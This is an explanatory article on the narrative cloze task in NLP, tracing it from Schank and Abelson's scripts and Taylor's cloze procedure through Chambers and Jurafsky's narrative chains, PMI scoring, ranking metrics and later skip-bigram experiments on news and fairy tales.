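# The Narrative Cloze Task: Testing Script and Event Understanding by Hiding an Event

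## Scripts, events and fill-in-the-blank tests

The narrative cloze tests whether a computer program or a person can work out a missing event from the events around it. The tester hides one event in a sequence from a story or news report and asks what it was. If police arrest a man, a prosecutor charges him, something happens, and he goes to prison, most readers would supply a trial or a conviction. The Stanford computer scientists Chambers and Jurafsky introduced the test in 2008 in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*. Other researchers have since adapted it into a multiple-choice question, a choice between two endings of a short story, and a free-writing exercise. The test combines the script, a theory of everyday knowledge from 1970s artificial intelligence research, with the cloze procedure, a fill-in-the-blank reading test from 1953.

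### The restaurant script

Writers often leave out events that readers can infer. In *Scripts in Memory for Text*, Bower, Black and Turner (1979) give the example of a three-line story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. The story contains no mention of eating, yet any reader will say that John ate, that he ate lasagna, and that he probably spoke to a waiter. A program that uses only the words on the page cannot draw these conclusions.

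In their 1977 book *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding*, the computer scientist Roger Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people store what they know about familiar situations as scripts. A script is a stereotyped sequence of events and roles, and mentioning the situation is enough to bring the whole script to mind. Their standard example was the restaurant. The psychologist Bower and colleagues adapted a version from the book, which runs roughly as follows.

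| Part of the script | Contents |
|---|---|
| Roles | customer, waiter, cook, cashier, owner |
| Props | tables, menu, food, bill, money, tip |
| Entry conditions | the customer is hungry and has money |
| Scene 1, entering | go in, find a table, sit down |
| Scene 2, ordering | read the menu, choose, call the waitress, order; the cook prepares the food |
| Scene 3, eating | the waitress brings the food, the customer eats it |
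| Scene 4, exiting | get the bill, tip, pay the cashier, leave |
| Results | the customer has less money and is no longer hungry; the owner has more money |

The order of events in a script is causal as well as customary. *Using Knowledge to Understand* (Schank, 1975) described a script as a causal chain in which each action creates the conditions for the next. For example, a customer cannot order before someone comes to take the order. Schank also pointed to a small sign of scripts in ordinary language. After "John went into the restaurant", a writer can mention "the waitress" without introducing her, because the restaurant script already includes one.

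Even this simple script branches. Schank treated only two of its events, the eating and the payment, as crucial. The rest have alternatives. A customer may order from a waiter or pick up a tray in a cafeteria, and may pay at the till or put the meal on a bill. Schank also wrote the script from the customer's point of view, and another role would need a different script for the same evening.

Bower and colleagues tested whether people really share such knowledge. They asked 161 Stanford undergraduates to list, in order, about twenty common actions in one of five situations. The 33 students given the restaurant situation mentioned actions 730 times in total, and only four actions were listed by just one student. The six actions with the highest level of agreement were being seated, looking at the menu, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. In memory experiments, readers of script-based stories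 tended to confuse actions stated in the text with actions that the script only implied. When a text gave the actions out of order, readers tended to recall them in the usual order. The researchers conceded that students at one university are a homogeneous group, so their agreement may overstate how widely people share this knowledge. Still, the memory errors are hard to explain without something like a script.

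Two further findings complicate the use of stories to test scripts, because people who know a routine often tell and remember the exceptions to it. The researchers had at first asked students to write a completely common, boring story about a lecture or a visit to the doctor, but many wrote interesting stories about boring lectures. In the last experiment, readers remembered departures from a script better than the script's own actions when the departures affected the character's goal.

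### Why hand-written scripts did not scale

Schank and Abelson supposed that each person holds hundreds of scripts. In the 1970s and 1980s researchers wrote scripts by hand for their programs, which was laborious by Schank's own account. They had to write a separate script for each role in each situation, with all its branches. They also needed rules for when a script applies, so that the word "restaurant" in a sentence about a fuel oil delivery would not make the program bring in menus and waitresses.

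Some situations also had no script. Schank's example was a man who wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and goes to get some arsenic. Readers understand this at once, though nobody has a routine for it. Schank thought it unreasonable to posit a want-to-be-a-supervisor script, and proposed instead that people reason from general knowledge about goals and plans. But the plan for the goal of power looked so complex that Schank began with a simpler world of talking bears in search of food. A method that took this much work for such a simple world could not have covered the range of stories in a newspaper.

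The alternative was to have programs extract script-like knowledge from text. Chambers and Jurafsky saw little progress on this between the early work of Mooney and DeJong in 1985 and their own, and attributed this partly to the complexity of the structures. They describe one attempt, by Fujiki and colleagues in 2003, that extracted only the 41 most frequent pairs of events from the first paragraphs of newswire articles. By the time of Modi's *Event Embeddings for Semantic Script Modeling* (2016), learning from ordinary documents or crowd-sourced descriptions had become the normal approach.

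A person who writes a script by hand can read it through and correct it, but nobody can do the same with the statistics a program collects from a million news articles. It is an open question whether those statistics amount to knowledge of how events are related. A fill-in-the-blank test is an easy way to find out, because the original text already contains the answers.

### Taylor's cloze procedure

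Wilson Taylor devised the cloze procedure in 1953 to measure how readable a passage is. Readability formulas of the time counted features of the text, such as short sentences and familiar words, but Taylor wanted to measure how actual readers responded to it. The name comes from "closure", the gestalt psychology term for the tendency to see a broken circle as whole.

*The Cloze Procedure as a Testing and Teaching Device* (Gibbs, 1976) describes the usual method. The tester replaces every fifth word of a passage with a blank of standard length and asks readers to restore the missing words from the context. The score is the number of words readers restore exactly, and the passage with the highest score counts as the most readable. Taylor deliberately used a mechanical rule to choose the words. If the tester deletes enough words this way, the blanks will contain every kind of word in roughly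 the same proportions as the passage.

Readers can do this because language is partly predictable. Taylor, drawing on the psychologist Charles Osgood, noted that people complete "Please pass the" with "salt" more often than with "sodium chloride" or "blowtorch". This predictability also led to the most serious complaint about the test. The psychologist John Carroll objected in 1971 that cloze scores depend on the words immediately around the blank, and that a reader could score points even on meaningless material if it kept the grammatical cues. If he is right, the test measures familiarity with phrases and very little comprehension.

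The evidence since then has mostly gone against the strong form of Carroll's claim. Špetla and Foltýnek (2026), in *Seventy Years of Cloze Testing*, found at least sixteen studies in their sample that tested whether cloze is sensitive to information beyond the sentence, and all but three concluded that it is. *Clozing the gap* (2020) reports on 449 items from fifteen passages, given to 675 native and 2,246 second-language readers, and on a separate experiment to establish how much context each item needs. Items could draw on the sentence or on the wider passage. What an item tests therefore depends largely on which word is missing, and a tester who deletes words mechanically can't control that.

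Some testers responded by choosing what to delete. A. Deyes's 1984 discourse cloze, as Chambers and Jurafsky describe it, removes whole phrases that a reader can recover from knowledge of discourse relations such as contrast and consequence. A made-up example is: "The old bridge was cheap and weak. The new one, by contrast, was ___." "Painted green" would be grammatical, but to arrive at something like "expensive and strong", the reader has to see how the second sentence relates to the first.

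### Hiding an event instead of a word

Chambers and Jurafsky illustrate word cloze with the sentence "I forgot to ___ the waitress for the good service". The answer, "thank", follows from the rest of the sentence. It takes some knowledge of waitresses, but "for the good service" is the main clue, and a reader who had never heard of restaurants would probably guess the word.

A test can instead hide a whole event from John's evening: he went to a restaurant, he ordered lasagna, ___, he paid and left. With no partial sentence to narrow the choice, the reader has only the neighbouring events and whatever they know about how such events follow one another, which is the knowledge that scripts were meant to capture. If Carroll's worry was that nearby words give the answer away, hiding the whole event addresses it by removing those words too.

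A drawback of this remedy is that the blank now has many possible answers. John may have eaten the lasagna, but he may also have sent it back or met an old friend. Another difficulty is that writers, as Modi observes, leave out events that are obvious to the reader. A tester can only hide an event that the writer chose to state, so the most script-like events, such as eating in a restaurant, will tend to be missing from the test. A narrative cloze built from real documents is therefore an indirect test of scripts.

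### Turning a text into events

To build such a test automatically, a program must first find the events and decide which of them belong together. In "The waitress served John. He thanked her," each verb has a subject, here the one who acts, and an object, the one acted upon. The waitress is the subject of "served" and John is its object. A program called a parser identifies these grammatical roles.

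In the second sentence, "He" is John and "her" is the waitress. When different words refer to the same person or thing, linguists call the relation coreference, and a coreference program finds these links. With both kinds of information, one can follow a single person through the text. John is the object of "served" and then the subject of "thanked"; the waitress is the subject of "served" and then the object of "thanked". Each list follows one protagonist, the person or entity whose successive events the tester tracks. The two lists describe the same exchange from two points of view, much as Schank needed a different script for each role.

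Roles carry information that verbs alone do not. Chambers and Jurafsky point out that a program might learn from raw text that "push" goes with "fall". It needs the roles to learn that the person who falls is the one who was pushed.

### Language models and embeddings

A language model is a device that assigns probabilities to text. The most common kind gives, for any stretch of words, a probability for each possible next word. After "Please pass the", a good model assigns a high probability to "salt" and a tiny one to "blowtorch". Multiplying these step by step yields the probability of a whole passage:

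P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". A tester can use a model in two ways. One can insert each candidate event into a story and see which version receives the higher probability, or one can have the model write the missing event by drawing one word after another from its probabilities. The link with Taylor is close. As Špetla and Foltýnek explain, developers train some language models by masking pieces of text and adjusting the model whenever its prediction differs from the original. The reading test has become a way of building the reader.

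An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model assigns to a word, an event or a longer text, so that items with similar meanings or uses get similar vectors. Modi gives the example of two stories, one in which John cooks spaghetti for dinner and another in which Mary prepares pasta for dinner. A program that only counts exact events treats these as unrelated, so it cannot apply what it has learned about one to the other. The embeddings of the two events are close together.

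The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For u = (1, 2) and v = (2, 1), the numerator is 4 and the denominator is √5 × √5 = 5, so the similarity is 0.8. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but the arithmetic is the same. Two sentences can score high without agreeing. "She won the case" and "she lost the case" occur in similar contexts, and their embeddings are often close.

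### Three choices behind every version

Špetla and Foltýnek conclude that cloze is better understood as a family of procedures than as a single test. The procedures differ in what the tester deletes, how people respond and how the tester scores the responses. The narrative cloze has varied in the same ways, and its versions can differ so much that their scores are only weakly related.

The tester may hide a verb with its grammatical role, a full clause, or the last sentence of a story. The position of the gap also matters, because an event in the middle must fit what comes before and after it, while an ending only has to follow from what came before.

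The system may answer with a ranked list of guesses, a choice from a set of candidates, or a sentence it generates. Experience with word cloze suggests that the answer format affects both the difficulty of the test and the skill it measures. J. D. Brown, a specialist in language testing, noted in 1980 that multiple-choice cloze, unlike open-ended cloze, probably tests only receptive skills. The multiple-choice format also requires the tester to find plausible wrong answers for every blank.

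A cloze test can be scored by accepting only the original word or by also crediting other good answers. Taylor saw little advantage in crediting synonyms, and the later studies that Gibbs reviews supported this for native readers, since exact scoring was simpler and ranked them about as well. For second-language learners, testers found that exact scoring could penalise valid responses, and many began accepting any answer that fits the context. In a more elaborate method, clozentropy, testers first give the passage to a group of native speakers, then weight each answer by how often that group produced it. Modi makes the same objection to exact scoring of the narrative cloze, which penalises semantically plausible predictions. The objection is stronger for events because a missing event usually has more plausible substitutes than a missing word.

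These decisions constrain each other. A tester who offers candidates can score by simple matching, but the quality of the test then depends on how good the wrong candidates are. Free-text answers remove the need for candidates, but the tester must decide whether "he sent the lasagna back" is acceptable when the original says that he ate it.

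## How the original test hides and recovers an event

Chambers and Jurafsky wanted a program to learn script-like knowledge from newspapers without anyone labelling events by hand or sorting articles by topic. Their program first found events that tend to occur in the same story, then ordered pairs of them in time, and then grouped them into separate chains. The narrative cloze tests only whether the program has found events that belong together. The tester hides a verb along with the protagonist's grammatical role, and the program ranks every event it has learned by how likely it is to be the hidden one. The score is the hidden event's position in that ranking, so lower is better.

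### Following one person through a text

The method assumes that verbs that share a participant are more likely to belong to the same story than verbs that do not. Chambers and Jurafsky call this assumption narrative coherence. For example, a report of a trial may also mention a storm that delayed the jury and an election that the judge once lost. The verbs "convicted" and "sentenced" belong together, and one sign of this is that the same man is the object of both. The assumption is only about likelihood, because a document may contain several stories and one person may do unrelated things in it.

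In the original test, an event is a verb paired with the protagonist's role, which may be subject, object or object of a preposition. A narrative chain is a set of events that share a protagonist, plus a record of which events came before others. The order is partial because texts often leave it unclear. For example, a report may mention that a suspect hired a lawyer and gave an interview without indicating which came first.

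Their example of a test item comes from a story about an American football player, McCann.

| What the story reports | Event |
|---|---|
| McCann threw two interceptions early on | (threw, subject) |
| Toledo, apparently his coach, pulled him aside | (pulled, object) |
| Toledo told him something | (told, object) |
| The news was that McCann would start | (start, subject) |
| McCann quickly completed his first two passes | (completed, subject) |

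To make a cloze item, the tester removes one event, such as (threw, subject), and gives the program the other four. The program must supply both the verb and the role, so "threw" with McCann as the object would be wrong.

The table also shows how much the notation leaves out. McCann's early throws were interceptions, meaning the other team caught them, but (threw, subject) would look the same if he had thrown a touchdown. "Pulled him aside" becomes (pulled, object). In a sports report, that could easily mean the coach took the player out of the game, but McCann was about to start.

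### Counting pairs of events

The program learned from 1,007,227 newswire documents from the Gigaword Corpus, all published between 1994 and 2004. Chambers and Jurafsky found that up to 18% of the corpus was duplicates, mostly reprints of Associated Press stories. They removed these by matching the first two paragraphs of each document, so that a reprinted story would not count as evidence more than once.

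Once the parser and the coreference program have run, the counting is simple. Chambers and Jurafsky (2010) illustrate it in *A Database of Narrative Schemas* with the sentence "John threw the ball until it hit William". The ball is the object of "threw" and, as "it", the subject of "hit". Because the ball fills both roles, the count for the pair (throw, object) and (hit, subject) goes up by one.

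In this sentence the shared participant is a ball. During training the program tracks every person and thing in a document, and only the test singles out a main character. The program also counts pairs of events that are far apart in the text, so a chain of five events such as McCann's contributes ten pairs.

The parser and the coreference program both make mistakes, and no one checks their output. Chambers and Jurafsky hoped that real connections would recur often enough over a million documents to outweigh the errors. To test how much the coreference program mattered, they replaced it with a crude rule that links two mentions only if their words match wholly or in part. Results on the cloze became 5.7% worse, so the method can evidently tolerate a good deal of noise in coreference.

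### Scoring a candidate

Raw counts are a poor guide to which events belong together, because common verbs occur with everything. In news reports people "say" things in almost every story, including stories about arrests. The program therefore uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two events share a participant with how often they would do so by chance:

pmi(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

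Here P(a, b) is the number of times events a and b share a participant, divided by the total number of pairs counted. P(a) is the fraction of all event occurrences that are a, and P(b) is the same for b. If the two events are independent, P(a, b) will be about equal to P(a) × P(b), so the ratio will be about 1 and its logarithm about 0. A positive PMI means the events occur together more often than chance would predict, and a negative PMI means they do so less often.

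To rank candidates for the gap, the program adds up each candidate's PMI with all the known events e₁ to eₙ:

score(f) = pmi(e₁, f) + pmi(e₂, f) + … + pmi(eₙ, f)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus contains one million event occurrences and one million event pairs. The known events are (arrested, object), which occurs 2,000 times, and (charged, object), which occurs 5,000 times. The candidates are (convicted, object), which occurs 1,000 times, and (said, subject), which occurs 100,000 times. By chance, (arrested, object) and (convicted, object) would form 0.002 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 2 pairs. If the program counts 40, the ratio is 20, and its natural logarithm is about 3.0. The table gives the remaining values, also based on invented counts.

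| Candidate | Pairs with (arrested, object): expected, counted | PMI | Pairs with (charged, object): expected, counted | PMI | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (convicted, object) | 2, 40 | 3.0 | 5, 50 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| (said, subject) | 200, 200 | 0.0 | 500, 250 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

"Said" forms five times as many pairs with each known event as "convicted" does, and still ends up far below it.

PMI has the opposite weakness, in that it can overrate rare events. Suppose (serenaded, object) occurs ten times in the same invented corpus, and one of the ten people serenaded had also been arrested. Chance would predict 0.02 pairs, so a single coincidence gives a ratio of 50 and a PMI of 3.9, higher than the PMI of "convicted". Chambers and Jurafsky therefore used a discount to lower the scores of rare words. They also tried the t-test, another measure of association, but PMI did better both by itself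 and in mixtures of the two.

### "Pleaded, admits, convicted"

Chambers and Jurafsky show the output for a chain of three known events: (pleaded, subject), (admits, subject) and (convicted, object). The six highest-scoring candidates are listed below. Their scores are on a different scale from the invented ones above.

| Rank | Candidate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (sentenced, object) | 0.89 |
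| 2 | (paroled, object) | 0.76 |
| 3 | (fired, object) | 0.75 |
| 4 | (indicted, object) | 0.74 |
| 5 | (fined, object) | 0.73 |
| 6 | (denied, subject) | 0.73 |

If the original article reported that the convicted person lost a job, and the tester hid (fired, object), the item would score 3.

The list is impressive as learned knowledge because all six candidates fit a criminal case and the roles are right, with the defendant denying and other people doing the sentencing. It is harder to interpret as a test result. Most readers would probably also guess "sentenced" before "fired", so the program loses two places for ranking the events as they would. Only 0.03 separates the second candidate from the sixth, so slight changes in the counts could reorder most of the list.

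The list also mixes events from different stages of a case. An indictment comes before a plea, and parole comes after a conviction. The program can suggest both because the sum does not depend on where the gap falls in the story. Chambers (2017), in *Behind the Scenes of an Evolving Event Cloze Test*, explains that the original test did not use text order because scripts concern the order in which events happen, and a document may mention them in a different order.

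Chambers and Jurafsky tested event order separately. They labelled by hand which events came before others in the same documents they used for the cloze, then had the program choose between the true order and a random one. It chose correctly 75.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the 24 chains with at least ten ordered pairs of events, accuracy rose to 89.0%. These results support the claim that the program learned something about sequence, but they do not count toward the cloze score.

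### Choosing the stories and the events

Chambers and Jurafsky trained their program automatically but built the test manually. They drew 100 news articles at random from 2001, a year also picked at random, and kept the test articles out of the training data. They then dropped every article without a chain of at least five events, which left 69 documents. Most of the rejected articles were interviews, recipes and other texts that weren't stories. They developed the program on ten other stories, which they chose by hand to cover subjects such as business, sports and obituaries. In his 2017 account, Chambers describes the test documents as hand-selected too, which conflicts with the original paper. He may have confused them with the development stories.

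In each article, the protagonist was whoever took part in the most events. The annotators wrote down every verb that involved the protagonist, along with the protagonist's role, except in the following cases.

- They skipped verbs inside quotations, which Chambers and Jurafsky say are typically not part of a narrative. A senator's remark that taxes will rise is not something that happens in the story about the senator.
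- They skipped uses of "be" that give a property, as in "John is happy". These describe a state, and Chambers adds that "be" is so frequent that it tells the tester little.
- They listed a repeated event once. If a chain contained the same event twice, hiding one copy would leave the answer in plain view. Frequent verbs would also take up many of the items, and a program could do well by always guessing them, which became a serious problem once later researchers generated their tests automatically.
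- They skipped verbs in headlines, and where one verb modified another, as in "hurried to leave", they kept only the main action, "leave".

Chambers and Jurafsky mention another filter in their 2010 description of the test set, which removed verbs that appear in a large share of all documents. The 2008 paper has no such rule, but the filter serves the same purpose of limiting the items to events that distinguish one story from another.

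The rule against repetition missed some repeats because the 2008 program treated different forms of a verb as different events. One of the 69 documents is a New York Times editorial with President Bush as protagonist, and its ten events include both (offered, subject) and (offer, subject). The others include "met", "appeared", "projects" and "thinks". It is hard to name a script that contains these events. The researchers did not select articles for familiar storylines, so the test measures how well a program predicts the events in ordinary news, whether or not they follow a script.

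A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the test is script-like. In 2010 Chambers and Jurafsky took the event groups their program had learned, each with up to twelve events, and found that on average 34.0% of a test chain fell within a single group. They remark that a story whose events all followed a general pattern would not be newsworthy. A person's scripts might cover more than the program's groups did, but the result still suggests that many of the hidden events are ones no script would supply.

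### The experiment

The researchers hid each event in turn and had the program rank candidates for it based on the remaining events in its chain. The 69 chains contained 740 events, each used as one test item, for an average of nearly eleven items per story. Items from the same story share almost all of their known events, so the effective sample is smaller than 740.

Chambers and Jurafsky compared three versions of the method. The baseline counted any two verbs that appeared in the same document, regardless of who took part in them. The second version, Protagonist, counted two verbs only if they shared a participant, but ignored the participant's role. The full version, Typed Deps (short for typed dependencies), also used the roles. When a hidden event was missing from a program's list, they gave it the last position on the list.

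| Version | What it counts | What it must predict | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | verbs in the same document | verb | 1826 |
| Protagonist | verbs that share a participant | verb | 1160 |
| Typed Deps | verbs with roles that share a participant | verb and role | 1908 |

The main result is the difference between 1826 and 1160, an improvement of 36.5%. The comparison is fair because both programs predicted a verb from lists of about 9,000 candidates and differed only in whether the verbs had to share a participant. The baseline performed very poorly at first because there were so many possible verb pairs, so the researchers improved it by removing pairs that occurred fewer than ten times.

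More training data also favored the Protagonist version. With only the first year or two of news, the baseline did better, but as the researchers added years, the baseline got worse and Protagonist improved. This is probably because more text adds more pairs of unrelated verbs that happen to appear in the same long article, and requiring a shared participant screens out many of them.

Randomly ordering 9,000 candidates would put the hidden event at about 4,500 on average, so an average rank of 1160 is much better than chance. But the program still typically ranked many wrong events ahead of the right one. The average also doesn't show how the ranks are distributed. Of the 740 hidden events, 26 were missing from the lists. If each of these took position 9,000, they would account for about 316 of the 1160. In *Skip N-grams and Ranking Functions for Predicting Script Events*, Jans, Bethard and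 colleagues (2012) later criticised average rank because it depends so much on the length of the list.

### Why the fuller model has no baseline

The average rank of 1908 in the table for Typed Deps, the version that used grammatical roles, doesn't show that the roles made the program worse, because that version had a harder task. For the other two versions, "convicted" is one candidate. For Typed Deps it may be several, such as (convicted, subject) for a jury and (convicted, object) for a defendant, and only one of them is correct. A hidden event can therefore rank lower simply because the list of candidates is longer.

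The researchers could not add roles to the baseline, because a role in this method is the protagonist's role and the baseline does not track a protagonist. They instead built the Protagonist version of their method, which drops the roles so that the comparison with the baseline is fair.

The experiment therefore supports the idea of following a participant through the text, but it does not show whether the roles help. Chambers and Jurafsky could report only that Typed Deps also improved with more data. They did not directly test the roles, although these are the most distinctive part of their definition of an event and their example of "push" and "fall" depends on them.

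### Solvable by humans?

Chambers and Jurafsky offer the task as a way to compare two programs and tell which has learned more about how events go together. They do not claim that even humans could solve it.

The McCann story shows why they were cautious. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, print the item with "start" as the hidden event. The remaining events are that somebody threw, somebody pulled him, somebody told him something, and he completed something. The notation leaves out the word "interceptions", which would have shown that the subject is football. The missing event might be that he left, refused, apologised or ran, and knowing football well gives a reader no better grounds for choosing "start". A footnote states that narrative cloze tests "were not meant to be human solvable".

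A person may fail this item because they don't have the story, whereas a program may fail because it lacks the relevant knowledge, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. This may not matter when comparing two programs, since an impossible item is impossible for both and adds about the same amount to each average. Jans and colleagues similarly write that many items have no single correct answer, so doing well means ranking the hidden event high in the list.

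That defence works only when the programs face the same items and rank similar lists of candidates, as the baseline and the Protagonist version did. Without human results, nobody can say whether 1160 is close to the best any reader could do with so little information or very far from it. A program may also rank hidden events higher by learning which verbs are common in newspapers, without learning anything more about stories.

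### Schemas and the released data

Chambers and Jurafsky (2009), in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Schemas and their Participants*, addressed two weaknesses in their earlier scoring method. The first concerned the kind of participant. One chain in their data consisted of the verbs "hunt", "use", "accuse", "suspect" and "search". "Fly" was among the program's top candidates because it had occurred with all five verbs, though not often with any one of them. "Charge" is much more plausible but scored lower. The score was a plain sum, so a candidate could rank highly through weak connections to every verb in the chain.

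Their remedy was to record which words filled the roles. People described as criminals or suspects are accused, searched and charged, but few of them turn up as participants in "fly". The new score for a pair of events e and e′ depends on a particular participant word a:

sim(e, e′, a) = pmi(e, e′) + λ log freq(e, e′, a)

where freq is the number of times the word filled both roles, and λ is a constant that sets how much this counts. The program tries each possible word and keeps the one that gives the whole chain, including the candidate, the highest score.

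The second weakness was that a chain follows only one person. If we consider only the person arrested, "convict" seems the closest match to "arrest". But the police arrest people, while a judge or jury convicts them. "Capture" is a closer match because it has the same two participants as "arrest". A narrative schema joins the chains of all the participants, so a new verb must fit both its subject and its object.

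Chambers and Jurafsky tested both changes on the same 69 articles, this time reducing verbs to their basic forms so that "offer" and "offered" would count as one. Participant words improved the average rank by 6.9% over plain chains, and schemas improved it by 3.3%. Combining the two, with similar participant words grouped into clusters, improved it by 10.1%. The test still required a program to recover one verb and one role, and the researchers acknowledged that it does not evaluate what a program has learned about participants. A program could learn that juries convict and police arrest, but this would improve its score only if it moved the hidden verb up the list.

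Chambers, who later moved to the United States Naval Academy, put the test online. The academy's *Narrative Cloze Evaluation Data* contains the development and test sets from the two papers and a file explaining the text format, so other researchers could run their own programs on the original 740 items or adapt them. *Temporal Event Knowledge Acquisition via Identifying Narratives* (2018) turned the test set into multiple-choice questions with five candidates each, and still chose among the candidates by summing PMI scores.

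## Ranking the guesses: metrics and language models

An average rank such as 1160 does not show how the ranks are distributed. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to summarize the ranks in one number, and the choice has sometimes determined which program scored best.

### Three measures of the same ranks

Let r₁ to rₙ be the ranks of the hidden event in n test items.

- **Average rank** is the mean of the ranks, (r₁ + … + rₙ) / n. Lower is better.
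- **Mean reciprocal rank** (MRR) is the mean of one divided by each rank, (1/r₁ + … + 1/rₙ) / n. It runs from almost 0 to 1, and higher is better.
- **Recall at N** is the share of items in which the rank is N or less. Higher is better.

Suppose two programs take the same five items, with these invented results.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks | 1, 2, 10, 40, 4,000 | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 |
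| Average rank | 4,053 / 5 = 810.6 | 400 / 5 = 80 |
| MRR | (1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.025 + 0.00025) / 5 = 0.325 | 0.013 |
| Recall at 10 | 3 / 5 = 60% | 0% |
| Recall at 50 | 4 / 5 = 80% | 0% |

Program B's average rank is ten times better than A's, entirely because A got one item badly wrong, but A is far ahead on the other measures. MRR depends mostly on the top of the list. Moving a hidden event from second place to first adds 0.5 to that item's contribution, while moving it from position 4,000 to position 100 adds less than 0.01. Recall at 50 counts positions 1 and 40 equally and gives no credit for position 51. Someone who wanted a program to suggest what a story had left out would choose A, because they would be unlikely to read as far as the sixtieth suggestion.

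### The length of the guess list

Jans and colleagues introduced recall at N to the narrative cloze in 2012 because they considered average rank unreliable. Average rank can penalize a program more for the same failure if it has learned more verbs. The guess lists of Chambers and Jurafsky ranged from about 2,000 to 15,000 events. If two programs with lists of those lengths both put the hidden event last, one scores about 2,000 and the other about 15,000. Recall at N counts both as misses.

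Jans and colleagues left out MRR because it has the same defect. This is true in principle, but the effect is tiny. Last place contributes 0.0005 to the sum on the shorter list and 0.00007 on the longer one. Later researchers did report MRR.

Recall at N also has a weakness, because someone must choose N. Jans and colleagues used 50 and found roughly similar results with other values. Others have since used 10, 25, 30 and 100, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

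They also compared the cloze with perplexity, the standard measure of a language model. If a model gives the events that actually occurred the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

perplexity = 2^(−(log₂ p₁ + … + log₂ pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct event a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely events, and a lower perplexity is better. Perplexity normally measures how well a model predicts each event from the ones before it, whereas in the cloze the model sees the events on both sides of the gap. Jans and colleagues thought this made the cloze somewhat more suitable for scripts.

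The cloze also uses only the rank of the right event, while perplexity uses its probability. Two models that give the right event probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03 get the same cloze score if both rank it first. In *Two Discourse Driven Language Models for Semantics* (2016), two models had similar perplexity but one did better on the cloze. Modi combined the two ideas by computing perplexity from the events on both sides of the gap.

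### Counting pairs in order

The original program ignored the order of events in a text. Jans and colleagues wanted to know whether order would help, and compared three ways of counting event pairs and three ways of ranking candidates.

Their example of counting is a short love story in which somebody sees Mary, she smiles, she kisses him, and she blushes. Mary's chain is (saw, object), (smiled, subject), (kissed, subject), (blushed, subject). A program can count its pairs in these ways:

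- Regular bigrams are pairs of neighbouring events. Mary's chain has three of them.
- 1-skip bigrams also include pairs with one event between them, which adds saw–kissed and smiled–blushed.
- 2-skip bigrams also include pairs with two events between them, which adds saw–blushed.

Skip counting suits scripts because a writer may leave out any step. It also yields more data. On a large news collection, 2-skip counting raised the number of event pairs from 737,103 to 1,201,185.

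For ranking, Jans and colleagues tried the original sum of PMI scores, an ordered version of it, and a method they called bigram probability. Ordered PMI keeps separate counts for "arrested, then convicted" and "convicted, then arrested". To use these counts, the program must know where the gap is. The tester therefore supplies an insertion point. If m of the n known events come before the gap, the score of a candidate f is

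score(f) = pmi(e₁, f) + … + pmi(eₘ, f) + pmi(f, eₘ₊₁) + … + pmi(f, eₙ)

Bigram probability replaces PMI with conditional probabilities, as in a language model:

score(f) = log P(f | e₁) + … + log P(f | eₘ) + log P(eₘ₊₁ | f) + … + log P(eₙ | f)

Here P(f | e) is the number of times f followed e, divided by the number of times e occurred.

The invented counts for the arrest story illustrate the difference. Assume that the arrest and the charge both come before the gap, and that they came first in every pair the program counted. The event (convicted, object) followed 40 of 2,000 arrests and 50 of 5,000 charges, which gives probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. The event (said, subject) followed 200 of the arrests and 250 of the charges, which gives 0.1 and 0.05. Multiplying each pair gives 0.0002 for "convicted" and 0.005 for "said". Bigram probability therefore scores "said" 25 times higher than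 "convicted", while PMI put "said" far behind.

A little algebra explains the reversal. For an event e before the gap and a candidate f, log P(f | e) equals pmi(e, f) + log P(f), apart from constants that are the same for every candidate. For an event e after the gap, the extra term is log P(e), which does not depend on the candidate. The bigram score therefore ranks candidates exactly as ordered PMI would if one added m × log P(f), where m is the number of events before the gap. This term favors candidates that are common in general, and its effect grows with m.

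### News, fairy tales and bad dinners

Jans and colleagues ran their experiments on 437 fairy tales collected by Andrew Lang and on the 788,245 Reuters news stories that remained after they removed lists of share prices and similar material. They set aside part of each collection for testing, extracted event chains from it automatically, and hid each event in turn.

The best combination of settings on the Reuters stories was training on every chain in the training text, counting with 2-skips and ranking by bigram probability. The table compares the ranking methods with the other two settings held fixed.

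| Ranking method | Reuters: average rank | Reuters: recall at 50 | Fairy tales: average rank | Fairy tales: recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 2052 | 0.195 | 1455 | 0.198 |
| Ordered PMI | 3584 | 0.169 | 2460 | 0.047 |
| Bigram probability | 502 | 0.518 | 1650 | 0.338 |

Bigram probability had more than twice the recall of PMI on the news stories. Ordered PMI was worse than plain PMI on both collections, so order alone did not help. Ordered PMI may do worse because splitting counts by direction makes them smaller, and PMI is unreliable when counts are small.

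Average rank and recall at 50 disagree on the fairy tales. PMI has the better average rank, but bigram probability puts the hidden event in its top 50 far more often. Jans and colleagues attributed this to average rank's sensitivity to list length, which matters most when a small training collection leaves many hidden events near the bottom of the list. Average rank can also be erratic. When they trained only on fairy-tale chains with at least five events, the bigram method's average rank fell from 1650 to 452, but its recall at 50 rose only from 0.338 to 0.346. Nearly all of the improvement in average rank must have come from hidden events that stayed outside the top 50.

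Fairy tales have simpler plots than news reports, and the researchers had expected them to suit the task better. They attributed the lower scores on fairy tales to the small size of that collection. They also conceded that only a small portion of the Reuters articles are true narratives, so the highest recall in the experiment came from a collection that is mostly not narrative.

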